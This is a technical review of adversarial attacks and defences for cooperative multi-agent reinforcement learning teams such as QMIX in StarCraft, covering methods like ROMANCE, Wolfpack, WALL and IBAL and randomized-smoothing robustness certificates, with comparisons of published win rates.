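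Suppose one wrong action would lose the team 5 points and another 4.8. A director that only minimised reward would always pick the first, so the team would never practise against the second. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the director would pick the first 55% of the time and the second 45%. Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum in their idealised setting. In StarCraft II and simulated driving, they report that ATSA withstood several kinds of false observation better than earlier methods and still played well when not under attack.

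### Penalising sensitivity

ERNIE, by Bukharin and colleagues, penalises an agent for changing its behaviour when its observation changes slightly. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 paper that introduced the IBAL method described below, gives the penalty as

R = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( π(o + δ), π(o) )

where D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. The penalty encourages a small Lipschitz constant, whereas Guo and colleagues' penalty encourages a large gap. In the IBAL paper's tests over six maps, ERNIE raised QMIX's average win rate under FGSM from 73.9% to 85.5% and left ordinary play unchanged, at about 97%. But simply adding random noise to the observations in training did slightly better, at 87.0%.

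MIR3, from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), also needs no attacker in training. It subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

r_t − λ I(**h**_t; **a**_t)

I is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, which measures how much the histories help to predict the actions. It is zero for an agent that always attacks, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for one that attacks after half of its possible histories and retreats after the other half. The argument for the penalty is that a failing teammate affects the others through what they observe, so agents that rely less on their histories overreact less. The paper derives the penalised reward as a lower bound on an objective that combines normal and worst-case performance.

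The penalty has to stay small, because a large one makes agents ignore their histories, and agents that do so cannot fight. On one StarCraft map, performance improved as the penalty's weight, λ, rose to 0.0005, but collapsed at higher values both with and without an adversary.

In tests of MIR3, an adversary trained to do as much harm as possible replaced one agent. This made the standard maps unwinnable, so the teams received extra units, such as four Marines against three. On six such maps, MIR3 withstood the adversary better than ERNIE and the other defences tested, with no loss in ordinary play. MIR3 added 17% to QMIX's training time.

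The physical test used the same kind of task as AMI's, in which ten robots, one of them hostile, gather in one place. MIR3 earned 14.29% more reward on average than the best competing defence. That team was trained with MADDPG, and nobody falsified its observations, so the result is only indirect evidence for QMIX teams with false observations. The penalty might also help against false observations, because they enter an agent's history, but the experiments did not test this.

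In the StarCraft tests, QMIX teams generally did worse than MADDPG teams. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* suggests that this is because QMIX assumes every agent contributes positively to the team, but it does not test what caused the difference. The monotonicity constraint does not imply that assumption, because it allows a hostile agent's action to lower the joint value as long as that action also has a low utility.

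### Replacing actions during training

Other methods change the agents' actions rather than their observations. Such training prepares the team for the consequences of a false observation but doesn't make the agent that receives it any harder to fool.

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROMANCE, a method that trains the team against a changing collection of attackers. Each attacker learns which agent to attack and when, and that agent then takes its lowest-utility action. An attacker can force only four to eight actions per battle, so it also learns not to use them all at the start.

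A team trained against one attacker may learn to withstand only that attacker. ROMANCE therefore rewards attackers for differing from each other and stores them in an archive, so older kinds of attack remain available for a while. In each round, it picks strong attackers from the archive, improves them and trains the team against them. An improved attacker joins the archive if it behaves differently enough from the most similar one already there. Otherwise, ROMANCE drops one of the two at random.

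Yuan and colleagues tested the teams on six SMAC maps against new attackers from separate runs of the same procedure. On average, ROMANCE won 83.1% of its battles, RAP, which trains against a group of attackers without an archive, won 69.7%, and plain QMIX won 32.4%. Without an attack, ROMANCE won 96.2% and plain QMIX 95.3%.

ROMANCE gave less protection when attackers could force more actions than in training. On 2s3z, it was trained with a limit of eight forced actions per battle. It won 81.6% of its battles at that limit, 66.7% at ten and 41.5% at 14. Plain QMIX won 26.7%, 12.2% and 2.8% at the same limits.

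These attackers change one agent's action at a time, which leaves the teammates free to help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that goes after the helpers as well:

1. The attacker forces a harmful action on one randomly chosen agent.
2. It estimates which teammates would adjust most in response.
3. It forces harmful actions on those teammates for the next three steps.

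The attacker uses a transformer network to predict how the battle would continue and to choose when to attack, favouring moments when the four steps together would lower Q_tot the most. It usually makes only one or two such attacks per battle.

In the second step, the attacker computes how a single learning update after the first wrong action would change each teammate's utilities, and picks the teammates with the largest changes. It doesn't observe which teammates actually help. The update passes through the mixing network, so the choice depends partly on the mixing weights. Attacking these teammates still did more damage than attacking those nearest to the first victim.

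The corresponding defence, WALL, trains a QMIX team against this attack. Lee and colleagues report these average win rates over six maps, in percent:

| Training | No attack | Random actions | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
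| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL did best in every column, including against the kind of attackers ROMANCE had trained against. In a recorded battle, its unattacked agents moved forward to protect those under attack. Against Wolfpack, training with random wrong actions helped about as much as ROMANCE's much more elaborate method, perhaps because neither prepares a team for attacks on several agents at once.

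### IBAL: splitting the team in two

IBAL attacks observations and actions together to stop one part of the team from influencing the other. The attack does not use QMIX's values.

At the start of each training battle, IBAL randomly divides the team into a small group G_1 and a larger group G_2. It measures the influence of G_2 on G_1 as the mutual information between what G_2 does and what G_1 then sees and does, given the history **τ** so far. This splits into two parts:

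I(**o**′_G1, **a**_G1; **a**_G2 | **τ**) = I(**o**′_G1; **a**_G2 | **a**_G1, **τ**) + I(**a**_G1; **a**_G2 | **τ**)

Here **o**′ is the next observation. The first part is large if G_2's actions strongly affect what G_1 sees, for example when agents in G_2 move into view. The second is large if the groups coordinate, so that one group's actions help predict the other's.

To reduce the first part, IBAL hides each group of agents from the other during training by setting the most informative observation features to zero. Testing every combination of features would take far too long, so it scores each feature separately for each pair of agents and adds up the existing scores when the groups change. On 8m, an agent cut off from its seven teammates loses 35 of its 80 features. In the example plotted in the IBAL paper, these features describe the teammates, so the agent still sees the enemies in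 range, but its teammates seem to be dead or out of sight.

To reduce the second part, IBAL sometimes replaces the actions of the agents in G_1. A network predicts G_2's actions with and without knowledge of what G_1 does, and each victim takes the available action that changes the prediction least. On 8m and MMM, that action is usually to retreat. Whenever the team wins at least 80% of its battles, IBAL raises the maximum frequency of these replacements by 10%.

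### How an attacked task becomes an ordinary one

QMIX has no special machinery for learning under attack, but the IBAL paper's main theorem implies that it doesn't need any if the attacker's rules are fixed. Each step of an attacked battle runs as follows:

1. The environment, in state s, produces the true observations **o**.
2. The attacker turns them into false observations **õ**.
3. The agents choose actions **â** based on **õ**.
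4. The attacker replaces **â** with the executed actions **ã**.
5. The environment pays the reward for **ã** and moves to the next state.

From the agents' side, the first two steps are indistinguishable from a bad sensor, and the last two from an environment that doesn't always carry out orders. The theorem therefore defines a new Dec-POMDP with that sensor and that environment built in. If the attacker replaces **â** with **ã** with probability π_adv(**ã** | s, **â**), the new transition probabilities are

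P̃(s′ | s, **â**) = Σ over **ã** of π_adv(**ã** | s, **â**) P(s′ | s, **ã**)

The reward changes in the same way. Suppose attacking earns 8 and retreating earns 1, and the adversary turns an order to attack into a retreat 20% of the time. In the new task, the order to attack is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 on average, and an ordinary learner can learn this value by trial and error.

The proof writes the value of a team's policy in each task as the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The two equations turn out to be identical. With γ below 1, such an equation has only one solution, so every policy has the same value in both tasks, and the best policy in the new task is also the best one under the attack. (The theorem as printed uses the intended actions in the transition probability. The argument needs the executed ones, as in the paper's own definition of the attack.)

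Yuan and colleagues had already proved a similar result for attackers that change a limited number of actions. They added the number of remaining attacks to the state, because an attacker with none left behaves differently.

Both results apply to a given attacker. FGSM doesn't qualify, because its perturbations depend on the agents' current weights and so change as they learn. IBAL's own attacker changes during training too, as its estimates improve and its attacks become more frequent. The theorem explains why standard QMIX updates make sense at any one stage. It doesn't show that training will settle on a good policy, or that the policy will withstand an attacker it never met. (Guarantees of that sort are the subject of the next section.)

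### The six-map comparison

The IBAL paper compares nine ways of training QMIX on six SMAC maps: 3m, 3s_vs_3z, 2s3z, 8m, 1c3s5z and MMM. Every team started from the same kind of QMIX model, pretrained for a million steps, and trained for 10 million steps. The results are averages over five random seeds. FGSM perturbed one random agent at each step with a budget of 0.1, and the "random" test combined noisy observations with occasional random actions. The table averages the published win percentages over the six maps.

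| Training | No attack | Random | FGSM | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack | IBAL's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 97.2 | 71.7 | 73.9 | 68.1 | 40.3 | 5.9 |
| Noisy observations | 97.5 | 80.4 | 87.0 | 72.6 | 55.2 | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 97.3 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 59.6 | 4.5 |
| FGSM | 97.4 | 84.2 | 97.1 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 9.2 |
| ATLA | 96.5 | 81.4 | 91.5 | 68.5 | 63.3 | 11.1 |
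| ERNIE | 97.1 | 81.1 | 85.5 | 72.1 | 54.7 | 7.1 |
| ROMANCE | 97.6 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 |
| WALL | 97.7 | 85.3 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 14.3 |
| IBAL | 99.3 | 89.1 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |

On 2s3z, IBAL's attack reduced plain QMIX from 97.6% to 3.1% and WALL from 98.9% to 13.5%, while IBAL itself fell only from 99.5% to 78.7%.

That attack is much heavier than the others, however. It replaces the victim's action at every step of the battle on 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, and at a quarter of the steps on the three larger maps. It also blanks a large share of the observations. Wolfpack interferes at only four to eight steps in a typical battle. On 2s3z, IBAL's attack hurts plain QMIX about as much as having one Stalker act at random did in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The last column therefore isn't evidence that breaking the links between agents is uniquely damaging.

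The paper also tested the teams with one randomly chosen ally disabled from the start. None of the competing methods was built around this test, which makes it more informative. The exact win rates were:

| Training | 3m | 3s_vs_3z | 2s3z | 8m | 1c3s5z | MMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 80.8 | 51.0 |
| Noisy observations | 0.0 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 10.4 | 81.2 | 71.9 |
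| Random actions | 0.0 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 22.3 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| FGSM | 1.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 | 21.9 | 80.2 | 67.3 |
| ATLA | 0.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 85.4 | 65.6 |
| ERNIE | 3.1 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 87.6 | 69.8 |
| ROMANCE | 0.0 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 86.5 | 71.9 |
| WALL | 0.0 | 37.5 | 7.3 | 25.4 | 80.2 | 77.1 |
| IBAL | 25.0 | 93.5 | 81.7 | 87.0 | 99.0 | 92.7 |

IBAL's lead here is very large. On 2s3z, it usually won with four units against five, while every other team nearly always lost. In a replay on 8m, wounded Marines fell back while a healthier one held the front, and the survivors then concentrated their fire. But on 3m, when all the allies started with 20% less health, IBAL won 1.7% of its battles, the same as plain QMIX.

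The reason IBAL does so well is less clear. Its groups last for a whole battle, so the team gets long practice at fighting alongside a member who contributes little. FGSM training and the random training methods pick a new victim at every step, and WALL's attacks last four steps. Removing either the observation attack or the action attack made IBAL clearly worse on 8m, and hiding random features helped less than hiding informative ones. But the experiments did not include random or lowest-utility actions in place of the least informative ones, with the same victims and frequency, so the benefit could come mostly from the persistence of the attack.

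IBAL's attack also reduced plain MAPPO's win rate to between 4.7% and 11.3% on three maps, so QMIX is not unusual in failing under this attack. IBAL training raised MAPPO's win rate under attack to at least 95% on these maps. The gains were smaller on SMACv2, which randomizes units and positions. In the Terran battles, IBAL raised the win rate from 60.9% to 78.1% without an attack and from 10.9% to 48.8% under its own attack.

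Training took an average of 47 hours over four of the maps for plain QMIX, 51 for ERNIE, 55 for FGSM training and 56 for IBAL. ROMANCE and WALL each took about 100 hours, and ATLA took 106.

### Hiding features or distorting them

IBAL zeroes the selected features, but it could also add noise to them or apply FGSM. The paper trained all three versions and published these win rates:

| What training does to the features | 8m | MMM |
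|---|---|---|
| Hides them | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Adds Gaussian noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Applies FGSM | 38.5% | 77.6% |

The paper labels these as results with one ally disabled, probably by mistake. Its full results give IBAL 87.0% on 8m and 92.7% on MMM with one ally disabled, and list 88.4% and 88.7% under IBAL's own attack.

If the test was IBAL's own attack, it hid features as the first version's training had, so only that version had trained for it. If an ally really was disabled, the result would be better evidence that hiding features prepares a team for losing a member. The figures for noise varied between seeds by about 13 points on 8m and 22 on MMM. FGSM came last on 8m but beat noise on MMM, so the clearest finding is that hiding features worked best on both maps.

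### Do defences carry over to other attacks?

The IBAL paper points out that defences such as FGSM training and WALL often do well against the attacks they were trained on but much worse under IBAL's. Several defences did carry over in part to other attacks, so the results don't show that defences fail against unfamiliar attacks in general. FGSM training raised the win rate under FGSM to 97.1%, and it added 21 points against Wolfpack but only three against ROMANCE's attackers. WALL trained only on replaced actions, yet it added 15 points under false observations from FGSM. Only IBAL's much heavier attack defeated all the other defences.

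In Guo and colleagues' tests, the strength of the training attack seemed to matter more than its type. Teams trained against PA-AD coped with the weaker attacks, but teams trained against ATLA failed against the stronger ones. ATLA training did help against FGSM in the IBAL comparison, with a win rate of 91.5%, but that test was much easier because FGSM attacked only one agent at a time.

IBAL's overall lead also comes mostly from the tests against its own attack. Averaged over all six columns of the large table, IBAL won 91.2% of its battles and WALL won 78.3%. Without the column for IBAL's own attack, the averages are 92.2% and 91.1%. The test attackers in that column came from different random seeds than the training attackers, so they were new to the team, but they followed the same method.

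A general problem with these trials is that researchers usually test a new defence against an attack they designed themselves. ROMANCE, WALL and IBAL each performed best in the paper that introduced them, and WALL and IBAL share three authors. Guo and colleagues' comparison is an exception, since all four of its methods came from other papers.

Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. Plain QMIX won 26.7% of its 2s3z battles under ROMANCE's attackers in Yuan and colleagues' tests, but about 54% in both the Wolfpack and IBAL papers. ROMANCE's own win rate varied less across the three papers, at 81.6%, 79.8% and 83.3%.

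None of these win rates was measured under the attack that Lin and colleagues used on a single Stalker. The closest test used PA-AD, which also steers agents towards chosen actions. On 2s3z, the team trained against PA-AD won 97% of its battles even when the attacker perturbed all five agents' observations. However, the perturbation budget was 0.05, whereas Lin and colleagues moved some features by almost half their range.

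### Are attacks on QMIX's values weak?

The IBAL paper also argues that attacks that minimise QMIX's values are unreliable, because monotonic mixing gives poor estimates for actions the team would not choose. The small games described earlier show large errors of this kind. In the StarCraft battles the paper presents as evidence, on 8m and MMM, value-minimising attacks made the victims move back and forth, while IBAL's attack made them retreat steadily.

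The win rates don't show that these attacks are weak. Wolfpack forces a victim to take the action with the lowest Q_tot, and it reduced plain QMIX's win rate from 98.7% to 39.4%. Because QMIX is monotonic, that action is also the victim's lowest-utility action, apart from ties. Wolfpack and ROMANCE's attackers therefore force the same kind of mistake and differ in whom they attack and when. When Lin and colleagues forced the lowest-utility action on one Stalker at every step, the team won 1% of its battles. IBAL's attack, which also controls one agent at every step on that map, reduced plain QMIX's win rate to 3.1%.

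Poor value estimates may still make an attack less efficient. In Hu and Zhang's experiments, an attacker that learned which action to impose did more damage with fewer changes than one that always imposed the lowest-utility action. The first attacker learned from the rewards the team received, so it did not need QMIX's estimates for actions the team rarely takes.

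## Certified bounds on the effect of a perturbation

An attack experiment can prove that a team is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because a stronger attack may succeed where the tested ones failed. The only evidence for the training methods in the previous section comes from such experiments. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many image classifiers that had seemed robust in tests. A certificate covers every perturbation up to a given size, whatever method the attacker uses. The certificates described here are computed from random samples, so each holds with a stated confidence, such as 99%.

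The condition 2Lε < m from the single-victim analysis is also a certificate, but it requires a Lipschitz constant, and those that researchers can compute for large networks are usually far too high to be useful. Randomised smoothing requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor access to the network's weights.

### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing turns an existing agent network into a new policy. At each decision, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation many times and notes which action the network prefers each time. It then takes the commonest action. Suppose that action has a probability of at least p_A under the noise, and every other action has a probability of at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an L2 length below R can change the smoothed choice, where

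R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of standard normal draws fall below 1.28. If σ is 0.1, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R = 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.128.

The proof treats a perturbation as a shift of the distribution of noisy observations. In the worst case, the network switches actions at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. With two actions, a shift of length d then lowers the top action's probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.1 lowers it from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.128 lowers it to 50%. Certifying a larger radius would require more knowledge of the network.

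The certificate applies to the smoothed agent, not the original one. It does not guarantee that the action is a good one, so the network has to play well under noise much larger than the perturbations the certificate covers. With 75 features and a σ of 0.1, the noise typically has an L2 length of about 0.87. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images so that they would perform well under this kind of noise.

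The probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from n samples and allows an error probability of α. Even if all n samples give the same result, the lower limit on p_A is only α^(1/n). With 10,000 samples and an α of 0.01, the radius therefore cannot exceed 3.31σ.

### Many agents, many tests

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) applies smoothing to VDN and QMIX teams and describes its method as the first to certify cooperative teams. Counting joint actions would be the most direct way to extend smoothing to a team, but agreement on a joint action falls quickly as the team grows. If each of five agents independently picks its usual action in 95% of samples, the usual joint action appears in only 77% of them.

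Mu and colleagues therefore count each agent's actions separately and give each agent its own radius. The smallest of these is the team's radius at each step. Each agent acts on its own observation, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker perturbs every agent's observation at once, each by up to the team's radius.

Each agent's certificate has its own chance of being wrong. If that chance is 1%, four agents have up to a 4% chance of at least one error at each step. Over 100 steps there are 400 certificates, and the chance of at least one error can reach 98%.

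Dividing α by the number of certificates brings the overall chance of error back to 1%. Mu and colleagues consider this too conservative and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of wrong certificates among those issued. For each agent, they test whether its most common action has a probability of at least one half. The p-value is the chance of seeing that action at least as often as they did if its probability were below one half. Suppose four agents have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.2. Dividing α by four gives a limit of 0.0025, so only the first agent passes. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the sorted p-values with 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the first three agents pass.

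With 10,000 samples, the stricter correction would have divided α by 400 and lowered the largest possible radius only from 3.31σ to 3.07σ.

### Weighting by importance

Before running the procedure, Mu and colleagues multiply each agent's p-value by its importance, because one agent's change of action sometimes doesn't affect the team's reward. They define importance as

IF_i = Q_tot(s, **a**) − Σ over a′ of P(agent i picks a′ under noise) × Q_tot(s, **a** with a′ for agent i)

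Suppose an agent picks each of two actions in about half of the noisy samples and has a p-value of 0.3. If its preferred action gives a joint value of 8 and the other gives 1, its importance is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5, and the agent clearly fails the test. If the other action instead gives 7.96, its importance is 0.02 and its p-value falls to 0.006. The agent can now pass, although it still picks each action in only about half of the samples.

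For such an agent, passing now means that a change in its action would not matter much according to the team's own value estimates, not that the action is safe from change. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are unreliable when some agents behave badly. Their proofs also don't show that the weighted p-values keep the error rate at α. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would multiply the corrected p-values by 100 and could turn a pass into a failure.

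### Searching for the lowest team reward

Mu and colleagues also compute a lower bound on the team's total reward, which the radius for each action does not provide. They simulate the episode and branch wherever an agent fails the weighted test. One branch follows the agent's most common action and the other its second most common. The bound is the lowest total reward at the end of any branch, and it holds for perturbations up to the smallest radius found along the way. If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch once its total exceeds the lowest final total found so far.

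The search also depends on the value estimates, since it doesn't branch for an agent that passes only because of its low importance. When the search follows two actions, the method computes the radius from their combined probability, which guarantees only that the two together keep more than half of the votes. If they had 26% and 25%, a third action could have 49%, and the smoothed agent would take that action even though the search never followed it. The bounds below are therefore weaker guarantees than those for a single smoothed decision.

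### VDN and QMIX compared

The main tests used two small grid games. In Checkers, one agent gains 10 points for each apple it eats and loses 10 for each lemon, while its teammate gains or loses only 1. In Switch, four agents have to pass through a corridor one at a time, and each earns 5 points for reaching its home. Each table cell gives the certified radius, then the lower bound on the team's reward.

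| Game and method | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 0.0117; 79.84 | 0.0221; 79.84 | 0.0309; 79.84 |
| Checkers, QMIX | 0.0144; 19.96 | 0.0369; 19.96 | 0.0384; 19.96 |
| Switch, VDN | 0.0147; 19.4 | 0.284; 14.4 | 0.036; 14 |
| Switch, QMIX | 0.0173; −20 | 0.0233; −20 | 0.038; −20 |

The VDN radius of 0.284 must be a misprint, because the radius cannot exceed 3.31σ, which is 0.199 when σ is 0.06. Mu's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Assessment of the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)*, repeats the figure. A value of 0.0284 would fit the neighbouring results and still be larger than QMIX's 0.0233.

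Mu and colleagues also attacked the teams with PGD. The reward under attack is an upper limit on the worst-case reward, and the certified bound is meant to be a lower limit. The two were equal in ten of the 12 settings. For VDN on Switch at a σ of 0.06, the team earned 19.4 under PGD, against a bound of 14.4, a difference equal to the reward for one agent getting home.

Mu and colleagues conclude that VDN earns more reward than QMIX but is less robust. The difference in robustness is small in some settings. On Checkers with σ = 0.03, for example, the radii correspond to probabilities of 65% for VDN and 68% for QMIX. The difference in reward is much larger. VDN's reward of 79.84 is equivalent to about eight apples collected by the high-scoring agent, and QMIX's 19.96 to about two.

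On Switch, a team that brings all four agents home earns 20 points before penalties, so QMIX's score of −20 is a failure. Its certificate guarantees only that small perturbations won't make a failed policy do worse. Failure can even make a large radius easier to achieve, because perturbed observations can't change the actions of an agent that ignores them and always does the same thing. A fair comparison of radii therefore needs teams that play about equally well.

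### Are VDN's agents lazy?

Mu and colleagues attribute VDN's smaller radii to how it trains. They argue that because VDN only adds utilities, one agent can settle for a simple strategy once its teammate has learned a useful one, while QMIX encourages every agent to learn. They point to Checkers, where one VDN agent always had a much larger radius than the other. The two QMIX agents had similar radii at a σ of 0.03.

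But the agents in Checkers have different jobs. The high-scoring agent should eat the apples, while its teammate should leave them alone and clear lemons that block the path. Unequal radii may simply reflect this division of labour, which the VDN agents seem to have managed far better. Sunehag and colleagues, who designed VDN partly to prevent lazy agents, note that some tasks need specialised roles.

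Laziness also doesn't directly explain a small team radius. The team's radius is that of its least robust agent, and a lazy agent with a simple strategy should be harder to fool. Laziness might reduce the radius indirectly, for example if the active agent faces harder decisions because its teammate does so little, but Mu and colleagues did not test this.

The thesis adds results for Traffic Junction, in which cars must cross an intersection without colliding. Mu certified teams of four and ten cars at the same three noise levels, and VDN had the larger radius in three of the six comparisons. VDN had the better reward bound with four cars, and QMIX with ten. The certificates therefore don't establish that either method of combining utilities makes a team more robust. The published tables also give only one figure per setting and don't show how much results vary between training runs.

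### How far the certificates reach

The perturbations that Mu and colleagues certified are much smaller than those in the StarCraft attacks that defeated QMIX teams. For a Stalker's 96 observation features, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 0.49. The largest certified radius in the table, leaving out the misprint, is 0.0384, which would allow a change of only 0.004 in each feature if spread evenly over all 96. The comparison is rough because the features of the two games may be scaled differently.

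Computing time is another obstacle. Every decision takes 10,000 noisy samples, or 1.2 million per agent for one 120-step battle. The search then multiplies that work, with up to 2^20 branches (about a million) if one agent is uncertain at 20 steps, and up to 16^10 (about a trillion) if four agents are uncertain at ten steps. Even for these small games, run times ranged from 30 minutes to two days.

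The search also simulates only one outcome for each joint action, so the bound doesn't cover every possible episode in a game with chance events, such as the random arrival of cars in Traffic Junction. The formula accounts only for perturbations to the current observation, not for errors already stored in an agent's recurrent memory.

### Certifying the whole episode

Single-agent research offers a way to avoid both the voting and the search. *CROP* (2021), Mu and colleagues' single-agent baseline, bounds the total reward with a Lipschitz constant for the smoothed return, but the bound is loose. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent adds noise to its observation once per step and acts on the result. The paper proves that the worst-case formula for one decision also holds for a whole episode, even if the attacker adapts to what has happened so far.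 The attacker's budget then limits the L2 norm of all the episode's perturbations taken together.

The paper leaves multi-agent problems to future work, but in principle a StarCraft team could be treated as one agent whose input is the list of all its members' observations. Suppose the team wins 97% of its battles under noise with a σ of 0.2, and the attacker's perturbations over a whole battle can have a total L2 norm of at most 0.2. The certified win rate is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.97) − 1), or about 81%, before allowing for sampling error. This limit permits only small perturbations at each step. Perturbing five agents by 0.0144 each for 120 steps would exceed it, with a total L2 norm of 0.35.

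*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average return directly and obtains tighter results. It also covers L1 budgets and limits on the number of changed actions, and the latter would suit Hu and Zhang's attacks. But the experiments used only single-agent tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

Much of the later work also concerns single agents. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains a policy to have a larger certified radius, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends certificates to objectives that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

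For teams, researchers have mostly studied other threats or other kinds of guarantee. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) proposes a defense for agents that exchange messages. An agent makes many provisional decisions, each from a random subset of the messages it receives, and combines them. The guarantee holds if the attacker falsifies messages from fewer than (N − 1)/2 of the N agents, so at most four in a team of ten. It doesn't apply to standard QMIX agents, which send no messages.

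*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes work by Zongo and colleagues on keeping aircraft apart when their observations are corrupted. Their training method computes damaging perturbations directly from the gradients of the value function and has a theoretical bound on performance loss. None of these papers gives certified bounds for a QMIX team in StarCraft. CPS-VO's *Certified Robust Learning for Multi-Agent Planning and Control*, an undated project summary, calls theoretical guarantees for control policies of this kind an open problem.
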